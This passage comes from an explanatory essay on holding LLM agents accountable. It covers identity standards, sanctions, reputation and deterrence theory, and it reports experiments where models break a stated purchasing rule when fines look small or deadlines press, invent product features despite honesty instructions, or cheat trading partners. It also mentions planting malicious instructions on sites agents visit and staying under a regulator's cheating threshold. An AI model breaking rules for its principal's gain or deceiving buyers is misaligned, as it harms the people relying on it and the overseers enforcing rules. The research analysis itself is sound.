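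A registry could rule that the record stays with the key. That would make the record easy to keep, but after enough changes to the agent, receivers would learn more from it about the operator than about the agent. That may be good enough for many receivers.

Arbel and colleagues want to solve both problems with a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. The company could act only by using a secure digital certificate, which would provide thin identity because every certified act would be traceable to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. The AI systems in charge would share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money and computing power. Companies that chose badly would tend to fail.

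The second half of this argument is speculative because it assumes that the AI systems in charge have lasting goals and can recognize which other systems share them, or that competition removes those that cannot before they do much harm. The A-corp's more straightforward advantage is that A would not have to work out which AI system wrote an order, because the company would answer for anything carrying its certificate.

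### Official work in late 2026

As of November 2026, standards bodies in the United States and at the United Nations are still deciding what to require, while China has gone further.

In the United States, the work is under way at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems and publishes practical guides. Booth and colleagues asked for comments by April on such basic matters as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. They proposed to start with agents inside a single enterprise and to leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That would exclude A's problem with a coordinator that another company runs. According to Biometric Update, NIST received about 650 responses and has since decided to consider consumer uses as well. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls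 the project "potential" and invites further comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. The group's published terms of reference limit it to preparatory work, and it will pass its results to other bodies that can turn them into standards. Possible topics include the properties of a delegation credential, changes to the X.509 certificates that secure websites, and ways to revoke trust. The terms exclude AI governance and protocols for AI agents. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November.

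In June, China announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on connecting agents. According to *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2026), a registration service verifies each agent, opens an account for it, and gives it credentials and a unique identity code. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the agent's identity. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The documents are guidance for now, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the authorities plan to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Giving each agent one code is difficult when agents can be copied or split, because it becomes hard to tell what counts as one agent.

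Even finished standards will not by themselves make anyone answer for a message. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards can define what evidence an agent has to leave, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who do not.

### The case against identifying every agent

If every agent had to identify its principal in every exchange, the logs would record much of what people do through their agents, such as which doctors, lawyers and journalists they contact. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked IDs to find valuable targets. If they knew which websites an agent often visits, they could plant malicious instructions there.

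Central registries create further risks. Someone who breaks into an organization that issues certificates may be able to impersonate any agent that relies on its certificates. An official who can suspend an identity code can cut off a critic's agent from every service that requires a code. People who lack the right documents may not get a code.

An episode from June 2026 gives both sides some support. According to Biometric Update, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Better identification would have let US users keep their access, but it would also have made it easier to exclude people by nationality, and governments might then do so more often.

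Supporters of identification reply that an agent can be traced without being publicly identified. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove that a real person is responsible for it without naming that person. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers can give criminal investigators information about a customer.

Cryptography can reduce the trust this requires. With a group signature, anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only the holder of an opening key can find out which member. The group can divide this key among, say, five organizations, so that three of them must cooperate to identify a signer. This prevents two corrupt organizations from exposing a whistleblower, but it also means that a fraudster stays anonymous if three of the five refuse to cooperate.

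Someone also has to decide how much proof of harm is needed to reveal who is behind a pseudonym. If little is needed, a company could unmask a critic by claiming a minor loss, but a stricter rule may mean that an agent that wasted an afternoon on a false assurance never learns who was behind it. For small losses like this, a deposit from the sender may be more useful than knowing the sender's name.

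## Which sanctions can reach an AI agent?

Suppose investigators have traced the order to delete customer records to the coordinator. Dana now wants whoever is responsible to pay, partly so that it doesn't happen again. A sanction deters a breach if

*p* · *F* > *g*,

where *g* is what the sender gains from the breach, *F* is the size of the penalty and *p* is the chance that the sender ends up bearing it. If the coordinator's operator saves $1,000 by not checking its orders and has a 25% chance of paying for a bad one, the penalty must exceed $4,000. The economist Gary Becker formalized this reasoning in 1968. The chance is often small because someone has to notice the breach, trace it, prove it and collect the penalty. If each of these steps succeeds 80% of the time, the sender pays in only 41% of cases, and the penalty has to be about 2.4 times the gain.

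The condition assumes that the same party gains from the breach, bears the penalty and decides what to do. With an LLM agent, the model writes the message, but the operator usually keeps the profit and pays the fine. The effect of a sanction therefore depends on whether it applies to the model or the operator.

| Where it lands | Examples | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent | Suspension, lost permissions, a slower connection | The operator starts another copy |
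| The agent's identity | A low rating, exclusion from a market | The operator registers a new name |
| The agent's stake | A forfeited deposit | The gain from the breach exceeds the deposit |
| The principal | A fine, damages | Nobody can find the principal, or it has no money |

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested measures against running agents in simulated networks. A supervisor could change an agent's rewards, patch its decision rule or throttle its connections. Across the simulated conditions, these measures reduced the share of compromised interactions by a median of 11.9%. Alqithami also proves that this share stays below 100% in the long run if the expected cost of intervening exceeds an adversary's expected gain. This guarantee is weak, since a share of 99% would satisfy it. The cost also includes the supervisor's own computing and messages, which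 need not hurt the adversary.

Changing the rewards works on these agents because they keep learning from those rewards. An LLM agent's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so it is less clear what it could learn from a penalty.

### The case that there is nobody to punish

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that LLM agents lack what reputation and sanctions need in order to work. They compare these agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states. A credit score for such a person attaches to a name, but a different personality may act under that name each time. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation system:

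1. The rated agent persists over time.
2. Its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
3. The same agents meet repeatedly.
4. Both the agent and the community remember what happened.
5. Others can observe the agent's conduct or get reliable reports of it.
6. The agent experiences a loss of reputation as costly.
7. New identities are expensive.
8. Others learn from seeing an offender punished.

People roughly meet these conditions because their bodies last, suffer and cannot be copied. According to Hu and colleagues, four features of LLM agents undermine those conditions.

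| Feature | What it means | What it mainly undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Modular assemblage | An operator can replace the model, prompt, tools or memory and keep the name | Persistence, prediction from past conduct |
| Persona fluidity | A new prompt can change the agent's character, and long conversations can shift it | Prediction from past conduct, repeated dealings with the same agent |
| Detachable memory | The weights don't change with experience, and others can erase or edit the stored memory | Memory, sensitivity to sanctions, learning from others' punishment |
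| Trivial fungibility | An operator can copy or replace the agent at almost no cost | Persistence, expensive identities |

On this view, punishing an agent serves none of the usual purposes. It cannot deter an agent that carries no expectations from one session to the next, and retribution makes no sense if the agent cannot suffer. Removing the agent achieves little when its operator can start an identical one in seconds. The agent also cannot reform. If its prompt says that it has been punished, it may write apologetically, but any effect on its behavior ends when the context resets.

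Hu and colleagues' argument is strongest on identity, where it matches the difficulties with copied, split and rebuilt agents. It is weaker in its use of formal results. Hu and colleagues say that punishing all newcomers destroys the market, but the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model do little harm. Hu and colleagues also rely on Cheng and Friedman's proof about fake names, which covers only symmetric reputation functions.

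Their condition about sensitivity to sanctions also combines whether an agent suffers from a penalty with whether the penalty changes what the agent does. Retribution depends on the suffering, but deterrence depends only on the change in behavior. A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, yet the prospect of one can change its conduct. Hu and colleagues answer that reputation influences a company because there are people behind it. Shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees may lose their jobs.

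### Sanctions on the principal

Most AI agents also have people responsible for them. An operator that loses business because of its agent can replace the model, rewrite the prompt, restrict the agent's permissions or stop using it. The agent's behaviour then changes even though the agent has learned nothing from the penalty.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents. A person at the start of a long chain may take the blame for something they had little understanding of or control over. Eventually there may be no principal at all, for example when an agent creates other agents or keeps running after its owner abandons it.

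A principal with little control over individual messages still decides whether to deploy the agent and what it may do unsupervised. If Dana's company has to pay for any records its agents delete, it has a reason to keep backups, even if it can't predict which agent will make a mistake. Such liability encourages precautions, but it makes careful principals pay for some accidents they could not have prevented.

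Liability works less well if the principal has few assets. Suppose an operator sets up a company with $10,000 to run a coordinator that can gain $5,000 from a false assurance. If the company has a 20% chance of having to pay, only a penalty above $25,000 would deter it. A court can order that much but cannot collect more than $10,000. Compulsory insurance could cover the victims' losses, and insurers might charge more for risky agents. Hu and colleagues point out that insurers still lack the statistical basis for setting such prices.

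An agent without a principal may still have something to lose. If it pays for its own computing, it needs money and suppliers, so it may have to stop if others seize its wallet or refuse to sell to it, whether or not the threat of this influenced its earlier behaviour. Hu and colleagues, who mention agents that control their own digital wallets, say instead that punishment has no target when there is no principal. The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues would make seizing assets easier, because the company could own property and victims could sue it. Hu and colleagues regard the proposal as a useful complement to their argument, since it makes the company answerable rather than relying on the agent's reputation.

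### Do agents respond to penalties they read about?

Arbel and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI agents themselves respond to liability, seizure of assets and damage to their reputation. They say that an agent needs no training on such penalties, as long as the penalties affect its goals and it learns about them while running. A sentence in its prompt might then be enough to inform it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt described a state regulation requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. Some versions of the prompt also stated a fine and the chance of an audit.

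| Fine | Audit | Chance of a fine at which the expected fine equals the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of runs when the rule was worded as a requirement and no fine was mentioned, in 34% with the small fine, and in 100% with the large fine. The company would have paid the fine, so this model was taking its principal's losses into account. Five other models complied every time even with the small fine, which suggests that they followed the rule regardless of what breaking it would cost. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only 25 times, but the changes for Gemini are too large to be due to chance.

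Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. On this account, stating a fine turns a prohibition into a price. But the prompt with the small fine also described an audit as unlikely. If the model had been treating enforcement as strict, that information alone might have led it to break the rule. The experiment changed the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

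The same experiment suggests that agents can learn from others' punishment. Hu and colleagues argue that they cannot, because agents have no shared memory through which such news could spread, but anyone who writes an agent's prompt can pass it on. When the prompt included news that a regulator had fined another company, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The prompts in these runs contained a neutral description of the regulation and no statement that the agent had to comply.

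Other text can cancel the effect just as easily. With the same neutral wording and small fine, a message about an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. An operator that wants a penalty to deter its agent therefore has to control what else the agent reads.

### Penalties that a platform imposes without knowing the truth

Okamoto and colleagues only described penalties to the models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, imposed them over several rounds. They had four language models write product listings for competing merchants. Even when told to be honest, the models often invented features, such as a certification the product didn't have. The simulated platform could not check these claims and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. In each round, it reduced a merchant's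 reputation *r*, a number between 0 and 1, by

*c* · (1 + λ*r*) · max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. Merchants with a lower reputation sold less.

The threshold τ protects honest sellers. With τ at about 7.5%, a seller with a complaint rate of 6% loses nothing, and one with a rate of 20% loses reputation only for the 12.5 points above the threshold. The term λ*r* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large at a perfect reputation as at zero. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91% under a fixed penalty proportional to complaints.

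To find out whether the penalty changed what the models wrote, Yang and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Penalty | Note added to the prompt | Effect on invented features |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | A general invitation to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | A general invitation to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | A reminder, after a fall in reputation, to reconsider what may have caused it | A large reduction |

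With the reminder kept in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma and 62 in Llama, both open models, and by 17 in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, both closed. Losing sales had almost no effect unless a note prompted the model to look for the cause. This supports Hu and colleagues' doubt that a sanction corrects an agent by itself, but shows that a few sentences can fix much of the problem.

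Yang and colleagues' design doesn't establish their conclusion that the models became honest out of self-interest, because every merchant that received the reminder also received the penalty. The reminder alone might have produced much of the improvement. When the researchers showed a version of the reminder in every round, merchants became more honest even when they lost nothing by lying.

The operator would probably have to add such a reminder to its agent's prompt. An operator that profits from false claims would have no reason to, but one that keeps losing sales would, and the reminder would then make the agent react to those losses. The penalty on the operator and the agent's response therefore depend on each other.

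### Exclusion without a lesson

A platform can also protect buyers from a merchant that never improves. When complaints reduce a lying merchant's sales, fewer buyers see its claims, even if the loss doesn't change the model's behaviour. A new copy of a removed agent can do harm only if others are willing to deal with it, and a market can slow the copy's return by imposing a wait or a fee on new names. Hu and colleagues dismiss removal because an operator can start a new copy, yet they recommend systems that monitor agents and automatically restrict, quarantine or terminate those that depart from their declared behaviour. These measures protect others in the same way as exclusion.

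*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a test in which deterrence was impossible. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. From round 51, the researchers added "trolls", simple programs that always cheated, until there were 16. Ng and Shen added a different mechanism in each run and measured the honest traders' average total payoff.

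| Mechanism | Total payoff | Compared with messages alone |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades for those who ask | 1,556 | +29% |
| Traders cut links to cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 | +12% |
| A regulator fines and suspends repeat offenders | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages alone | 1,209 | n/a |
| Traders sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 | −7% |
| Everyone sees a reputation score | 1,105 | −9% |
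| Victims complain to a court | 852 | −30% |
| Traders pay to punish others | 685 | −43% |

Honest traders did better when they could cut links, although the trolls could not have learned from any penalty. Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the mediator and paid punishment.

### Who pays to punish?

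Whoever imposes a sanction bears the trouble of doing so and may get nothing in return. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, the same kind of game as the common pool in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. In one version, seven players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally among them. Each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player who keeps all 20 ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than by contributing them.

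Now suppose a player can spend one token to take three from another player. If all six others spend a token to punish the free-rider, it loses 18 tokens and gains nothing by having kept its own. If one of the six doesn't, the free-rider loses only 15 and is still better off than if it had contributed. When a punished player starts to contribute everything, each other player gains 4.6 tokens a round, including those who didn't help punish it. Everyone would therefore prefer that someone else did the punishing, which economists call a second-order free-rider problem.

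People often punish other players, and Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that this sustains cooperation, according to *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares LLM agents with people in a similar game for groups of four. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

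In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model play the seven-player game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend. For each token spent, a member could either take three tokens from another member as a punishment or give them one as a reward. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. The table shows some of the models.

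| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents contributed as much as people did but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The punishments they received can hardly explain their contributions, although they may have wanted to avoid future punishments or earn rewards. The medium version of o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half its tokens, so the option to punish did not produce full cooperation.

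Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that models trained to reason cooperated less than the others. They tested models available in early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. They also gave the agents new labels in every round, so an agent could punish a low contribution it had just seen but could not track an offender across rounds.

Other experiments also suggest that LLM agents tend to leave punishment to an authority. Across 30 runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself, and never proposed that an agent give up some of its own payoff to punish another. *Outraged AI* (2025) suggests otherwise. In its experiments, models acted as unaffected observers who could punish unfairness, and it concludes that they give more weight to emotion than to cost.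 The models reported these emotions themselves.

In Ng and Shen's marketplace, a trader could anonymously spend one unit to take three from any other trader, and this mechanism ranked last. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, in which agents left the punishing to others, but that doesn't fit the results well. If nobody had used the sanctions, payoffs should have stayed near those with messages alone. Instead, they were already 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. It seems more likely that the traders harmed each other with the sanctions or traded less for fear of them.

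### A judge who cannot collect

Medieval merchants faced a similar problem at the Champagne fairs, where they traded with strangers from distant towns. Hu and colleagues name the law merchant, a system of private commercial judges, as an early reputation mechanism. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how such a judge could keep traders honest without any power to seize goods or imprison anyone. In each round, traders meet new partners and do the following:

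1. Before a trade, each trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. Only traders who have asked can complain later.
2. They trade, and either of them can cheat.
3. A cheated trader can pay to bring a complaint. If the judge finds that it is true, he awards damages.
4. The cheat can pay or refuse. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment.

For example, suppose an honest trade is worth 3 to each trader and a cheat gets 5. The judge charges 0.25 for an enquiry and 0.5 for a complaint, and he awards damages of 4. A victim has a reason to complain because the damages are more than the complaint fee. A trader gains 2 by cheating but then owes 4, so he is worse off cheating if he expects to pay the damages. He will pay them if his future trade is worth more than 4. Each later round is worth 2.75 to him after the enquiry fee, and he loses all of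 this future trade if he leaves a judgment unpaid. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that loss is 24.75. He should therefore pay as long as δ is at least about 0.59.

Traders also have a reason to pay for the enquiry, since those who don't have no right to complain and a partner can safely cheat them. Victims complain to get damages, others check the record to protect themselves, and cheats pay so that they can go on trading, so the system doesn't need anybody to punish out of public spirit. But it does depend on the judge being honest, because he could extort money from honest traders by threatening to record false judgments.

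The court in Ng and Shen's marketplace gave victims much less incentive to complain. Filing a complaint cost 1, winning brought the victim 3, and losing brought a further fine of 2. A victim therefore stood to gain 2 or lose 3, so complaining was profitable on average only if the chance of winning was above 60%. Ng and Shen report that the agents rarely took cheats to court. Higher damages might have changed this, but the experiment used only one set of fees.

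Two of their other mechanisms work without complaints. The regulator, which Ng and Shen adapted from a proposal for policing collusion between AI agents, monitors all trades and escalates from a warning to fines and then to a three-round suspension. One trigger is cheating in more than 40% of trades over five rounds, so an agent that cheats in two trades out of five, with a different partner each time, can stay within this limit. The mediator prevents cheating when both sides use it, because it carries out the exchange itself. It can do this for goods that it can hand over, but it could not have made agent B start the database merge.

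For work like the merge, a judge of the medieval kind may be more useful, provided that he records unpaid judgments against the coordinator's operator. Every agent that the operator runs then loses its trading partners until the operator pays. If he records a judgment only against the coordinator's name, the operator can drop the name and keep the money.

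## What happens to deterrence when the sender is unknown?

The medieval judge could record an unpaid judgment because he knew who owed it. An agent often knows less. It may be unable to identify who sent it a threat or who committed a breach against it. Both situations weaken deterrence, but for different reasons.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a series of local competitors, one in each town. Each competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs them both money. Selten showed that if all the players are fully rational, the chain never starts a price war, even though one would expect it to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market. The last competitor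 knows this and opens a shop, whatever happened before. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares that market too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

The contest for the computing block has the same structure if B faces a series of agents. B warns each of them, as before, that it will claim the block if they do. Whoever claims it alone still gets 7 and the other gets 2, while a crash leaves both with 0. By Selten's argument, the next agent would still expect B to back down even if B had crashed ninety jobs in a row.

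### How a small doubt makes threats work

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. A weak chain, which loses money by fighting, can then fight to pass for a strong one. If it fails to fight, everyone knows that it is weak.

In the computing example, let *p* be the probability that B is strong and prefers a crash to backing down. The last agent gets 7(1 − *p*) on average by claiming the block and 2 by giving way, so it gives way only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

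The second-to-last agent gives way at a lower *p* than the last one. Suppose it puts *p* at 60%. If a weak B always answered a claim with a crash, the crash would reveal nothing, and the last agent would still claim the block. So in equilibrium, a weak B causes a crash only 60% of the time. A crash then raises *p* to 71%, just enough to make the last agent hesitate. The second-to-last agent therefore faces an 84% chance of a crash (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) and gives way.

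The same reasoning extends further back. When *n* agents have yet to choose, including the present one, it gives way if

*p* > (5/7)ⁿ.

If B faces a hundred agents and *p* is only 1%, the first 87 give way, and B gets 7 from each without crashing any jobs. But a weak B that cares too little about the future would back down at the first challenge. With these payoffs, that happens if its discount factor is below about 0.29.

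*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result from a different kind of uncertainty. The firm in its model always loses by fighting, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as fighting everyone. This assumption suits software because an operator can program an agent to retaliate every time. Without any such uncertainty, competitors have no reason to expect a firm to repeat its past behavior.

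These results show that a reputation for carrying out threats can deter opponents, but not that it always will. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by assuming the right small doubt. They also find that maintaining a reputation can bring losses when the opponent has one to protect too. Two such opponents may keep fighting, each hoping the other gives in first, even if both will almost certainly lose by it in the short run.

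### Why an unnamed sender cannot do the same

B's reputation depends on later agents knowing what B did earlier. If warnings come from unnamed senders instead, an agent that receives one after a crash can't tell whether it comes from the sender that caused the crash. A weak sender would therefore lose 2 by crashing the jobs and gain nothing later, so it backs down. Every agent is then in the same position as the last one in the series and gives way only if *p* is above 71%. A *p* of 1%, which protected B from 87 of 100 agents, doesn't protect an unnamed sender from any.

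Unnamed senders might share a reputation, because agents that hear of many anonymous threats being carried out will take the next one more seriously. But a sender that makes one in a thousand of these threats bears the full burden of carrying out its own and gets only about a thousandth of the benefit. Bluffers can also exploit the shared reputation without carrying out their threats, so agents soon stop believing anonymous threats.

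A sender can make its threats credible without revealing who it is. If it signs every threat with the same key, receivers can link the threats to one another, and the pseudonym acquires a reputation. A sender doesn't need a reputation if it binds itself in advance in a way the receiver can verify.

### Sparing those who comply

A threat contains a promise to spare the receiver if it complies. Suppose an unknown sender demands a payment of 2 from an agent and threatens to delete data worth 5. Let *t* be the chance that the agent loses the data if it refuses, and *r* the chance that it loses the data even if it pays. Paying is better if

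2 + 5*r* < 5*t*,

which means that *t* must exceed *r* by more than 0.4. If *t* is 0.6, the agent should pay when *r* is 0.1 but not when *r* is 0.3. A sender that seems ruthless enough to delete the data may also seem ruthless enough to delete it after taking the money.

A sender that makes many ransom demands under one name has a reason to spare those who pay, because otherwise its next victims won't pay. An untraceable sender can take the money and return under another name, and the agent won't know whether the new demand comes from the same sender. The sender may have no reason to delete the data of someone who has paid, but the agent can't rely on this without knowing what the sender wants.

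The same problem affects threats with a legitimate purpose. An unsigned message might tell an agent to stop using the cluster by noon or lose its account. An agent that obeys loses an afternoon's work and may lose the account anyway.

### Punishing the right party

When nobody knows who committed a breach, an innocent agent may pay for it. The earlier condition for deterrence, *p* · *F* > *g*, assumed that only the guilty ever bear the penalty. Now let *p*₁ be the chance that an agent bears the penalty *F* if it commits the breach, and *p*₀ the chance that it does so if it holds back. The breach is worth *g* − *p*₁*F* on average, and holding back is worth −*p*₀*F*. The agent therefore holds back if

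*F* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *g*.

Suppose a breach gains an agent 2 and the penalty is 5. If the agent has a 0.6 chance of being penalized when it commits the breach and a 0.1 chance when it doesn't, the breach adds 2.5 to its expected penalty, which is enough to deter it. If the second chance is 0.3, the breach adds only 1.5, so the agent does better by committing it, even though guilty agents are penalized just as often as before. A penalty above 6.7 would restore deterrence, but an agent that always behaved well would then lose at least 2 per round on average, compared with 0.5 in the first case.

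*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models cyberattacks in which the defender can't be certain who attacked. At any one time, at most one of several attackers has an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. It wants to punish the guilty but is worse off if it hits an innocent party, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a party's guilt.

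The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each:

- It can miss an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.
- It can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
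- It can see an attack where there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion to the FBI. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had been running a test.

In the model, *p*₀ includes only the risk of a false alarm on the occasion when the attacker could have attacked. An attacker may also be punished for what others do on other occasions, but holding back does not prevent this, so this risk does not affect its choice.

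### How attackers hide behind one another

Suppose the database's logs name the right agent 80% of the time and another agent 20% of the time, and the owner punishes an agent only if it is at least 75% sure. If A and B commit breaches equally often, a log that names B is right 80% of the time, so the owner punishes B. Now A starts to commit four times as many breaches. When a log names B, the chance that B is guilty falls to

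0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 50%,

so the owner stops punishing B. B can then commit more breaches at no risk, which in turn makes A look slightly less suspicious.

Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. A defender that watches only the worst offender therefore makes it easier for the others to attack without being blamed. In an article on US policy, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that focusing on China and Russia and responding forcefully to every attack would tempt other adversaries to attack and risk punishing the wrong one.

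### When better detection weakens deterrence

A defender that gets better at detecting attacks can suffer more of them as a result. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran retaliates against Israel or Saudi Arabia only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then installs a system that detects all of them, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks.

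| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Israel is guilty when the evidence points to it | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that Saudi Arabia is guilty when the evidence points to it | 100% | 50% |
| Israel attacks when it has an opportunity | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has an opportunity | 50% | 100% |

Iran can no longer rely on evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that basis. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran cannot rely on evidence against Israel either and ends up never retaliating.

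More precise evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can detect it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. An alarm without the code now seems more likely to be false, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate after one. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%. Signatures might affect agents in a similar way. Owners who get used to identifying culprits by their signatures may hesitate to punish anyone for an unsigned message.

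In this model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender, as does catching more attacks if the evidence from these attacks points only to the right attacker. But the defender would do better to miss an attack completely than to detect it and be too unsure to punish the attacker, because the uncertain evidence is no use against the guilty party and makes it harder to be sure about others.

The defender can also do better by committing to a policy in advance. The best policy deters every attacker at least as well as having no commitment, but the defender may retaliate less after very ambiguous evidence. Giving the defender a milder penalty can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it whenever it has doubts. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, add messages from the defender about its ability to retaliate,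 and find that these deter an attacker in some equilibria.

The warnings about better detection assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. The warnings also come from a theory that is illustrated with historical cases but not tested on data.

### Planting false evidence

An attacker can also frame someone else. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, an attacker prefers to imitate parties that are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify. When the evidence points to such a party, the defender readily believes it. The possibility of framing also helps notorious attackers, because they can plausibly claim that someone has framed them.

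An agent with a record of broken promises is a good target for impersonation because few receivers will believe its operator's denials. If the operator does not protect the agent's key, others may use it to sign their own false assurances.

### Agents that share a model or a principal

Agents that run on the same model may leave similar evidence, such as the same wording or mistakes. Suppose ten agents from different companies use one model, and the owner of a database can establish only that one of them deleted its records. If the owner punishes one at random, the guilty agent has a 10% chance of being punished. If that agent gains 2 from the deletion, the penalty would have to be above 20 to deter it. Using a popular model also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to avoid blame, especially if other agents that use the model already have a bad reputation.

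The problem largely disappears if all ten agents belong to one operator. The owner can then charge the operator without knowing which agent was responsible, since the operator chose every agent's instructions and permissions. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, nobody had to identify the individual agents to know that they were OpenAI's. But operators have a reason to register their agents under separate companies to avoid such penalties.

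There is only weak evidence that agents with the same model but different principals would all have done the same thing, so this is a poor reason to treat them as a single agent. Their prompts, memories and tools differ, and in the games of Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-30B seldom gave the same answer five times even to an identical question. If a defect in the model caused the breach, that is a reason to hold the model's developer responsible rather than every company that uses it.

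### Punishing the whole group

The owner of the database could punish all ten agents whenever it discovers a breach. Suppose it detects every breach and, in any round with at least one, imposes a single penalty of 5 on each agent. An agent that expects the other nine to behave then knows that its own breach will bring the penalty. But if another agent commits a breach, holding back doesn't spare an agent the penalty, because all ten are punished anyway. The table shows the results under these assumptions.

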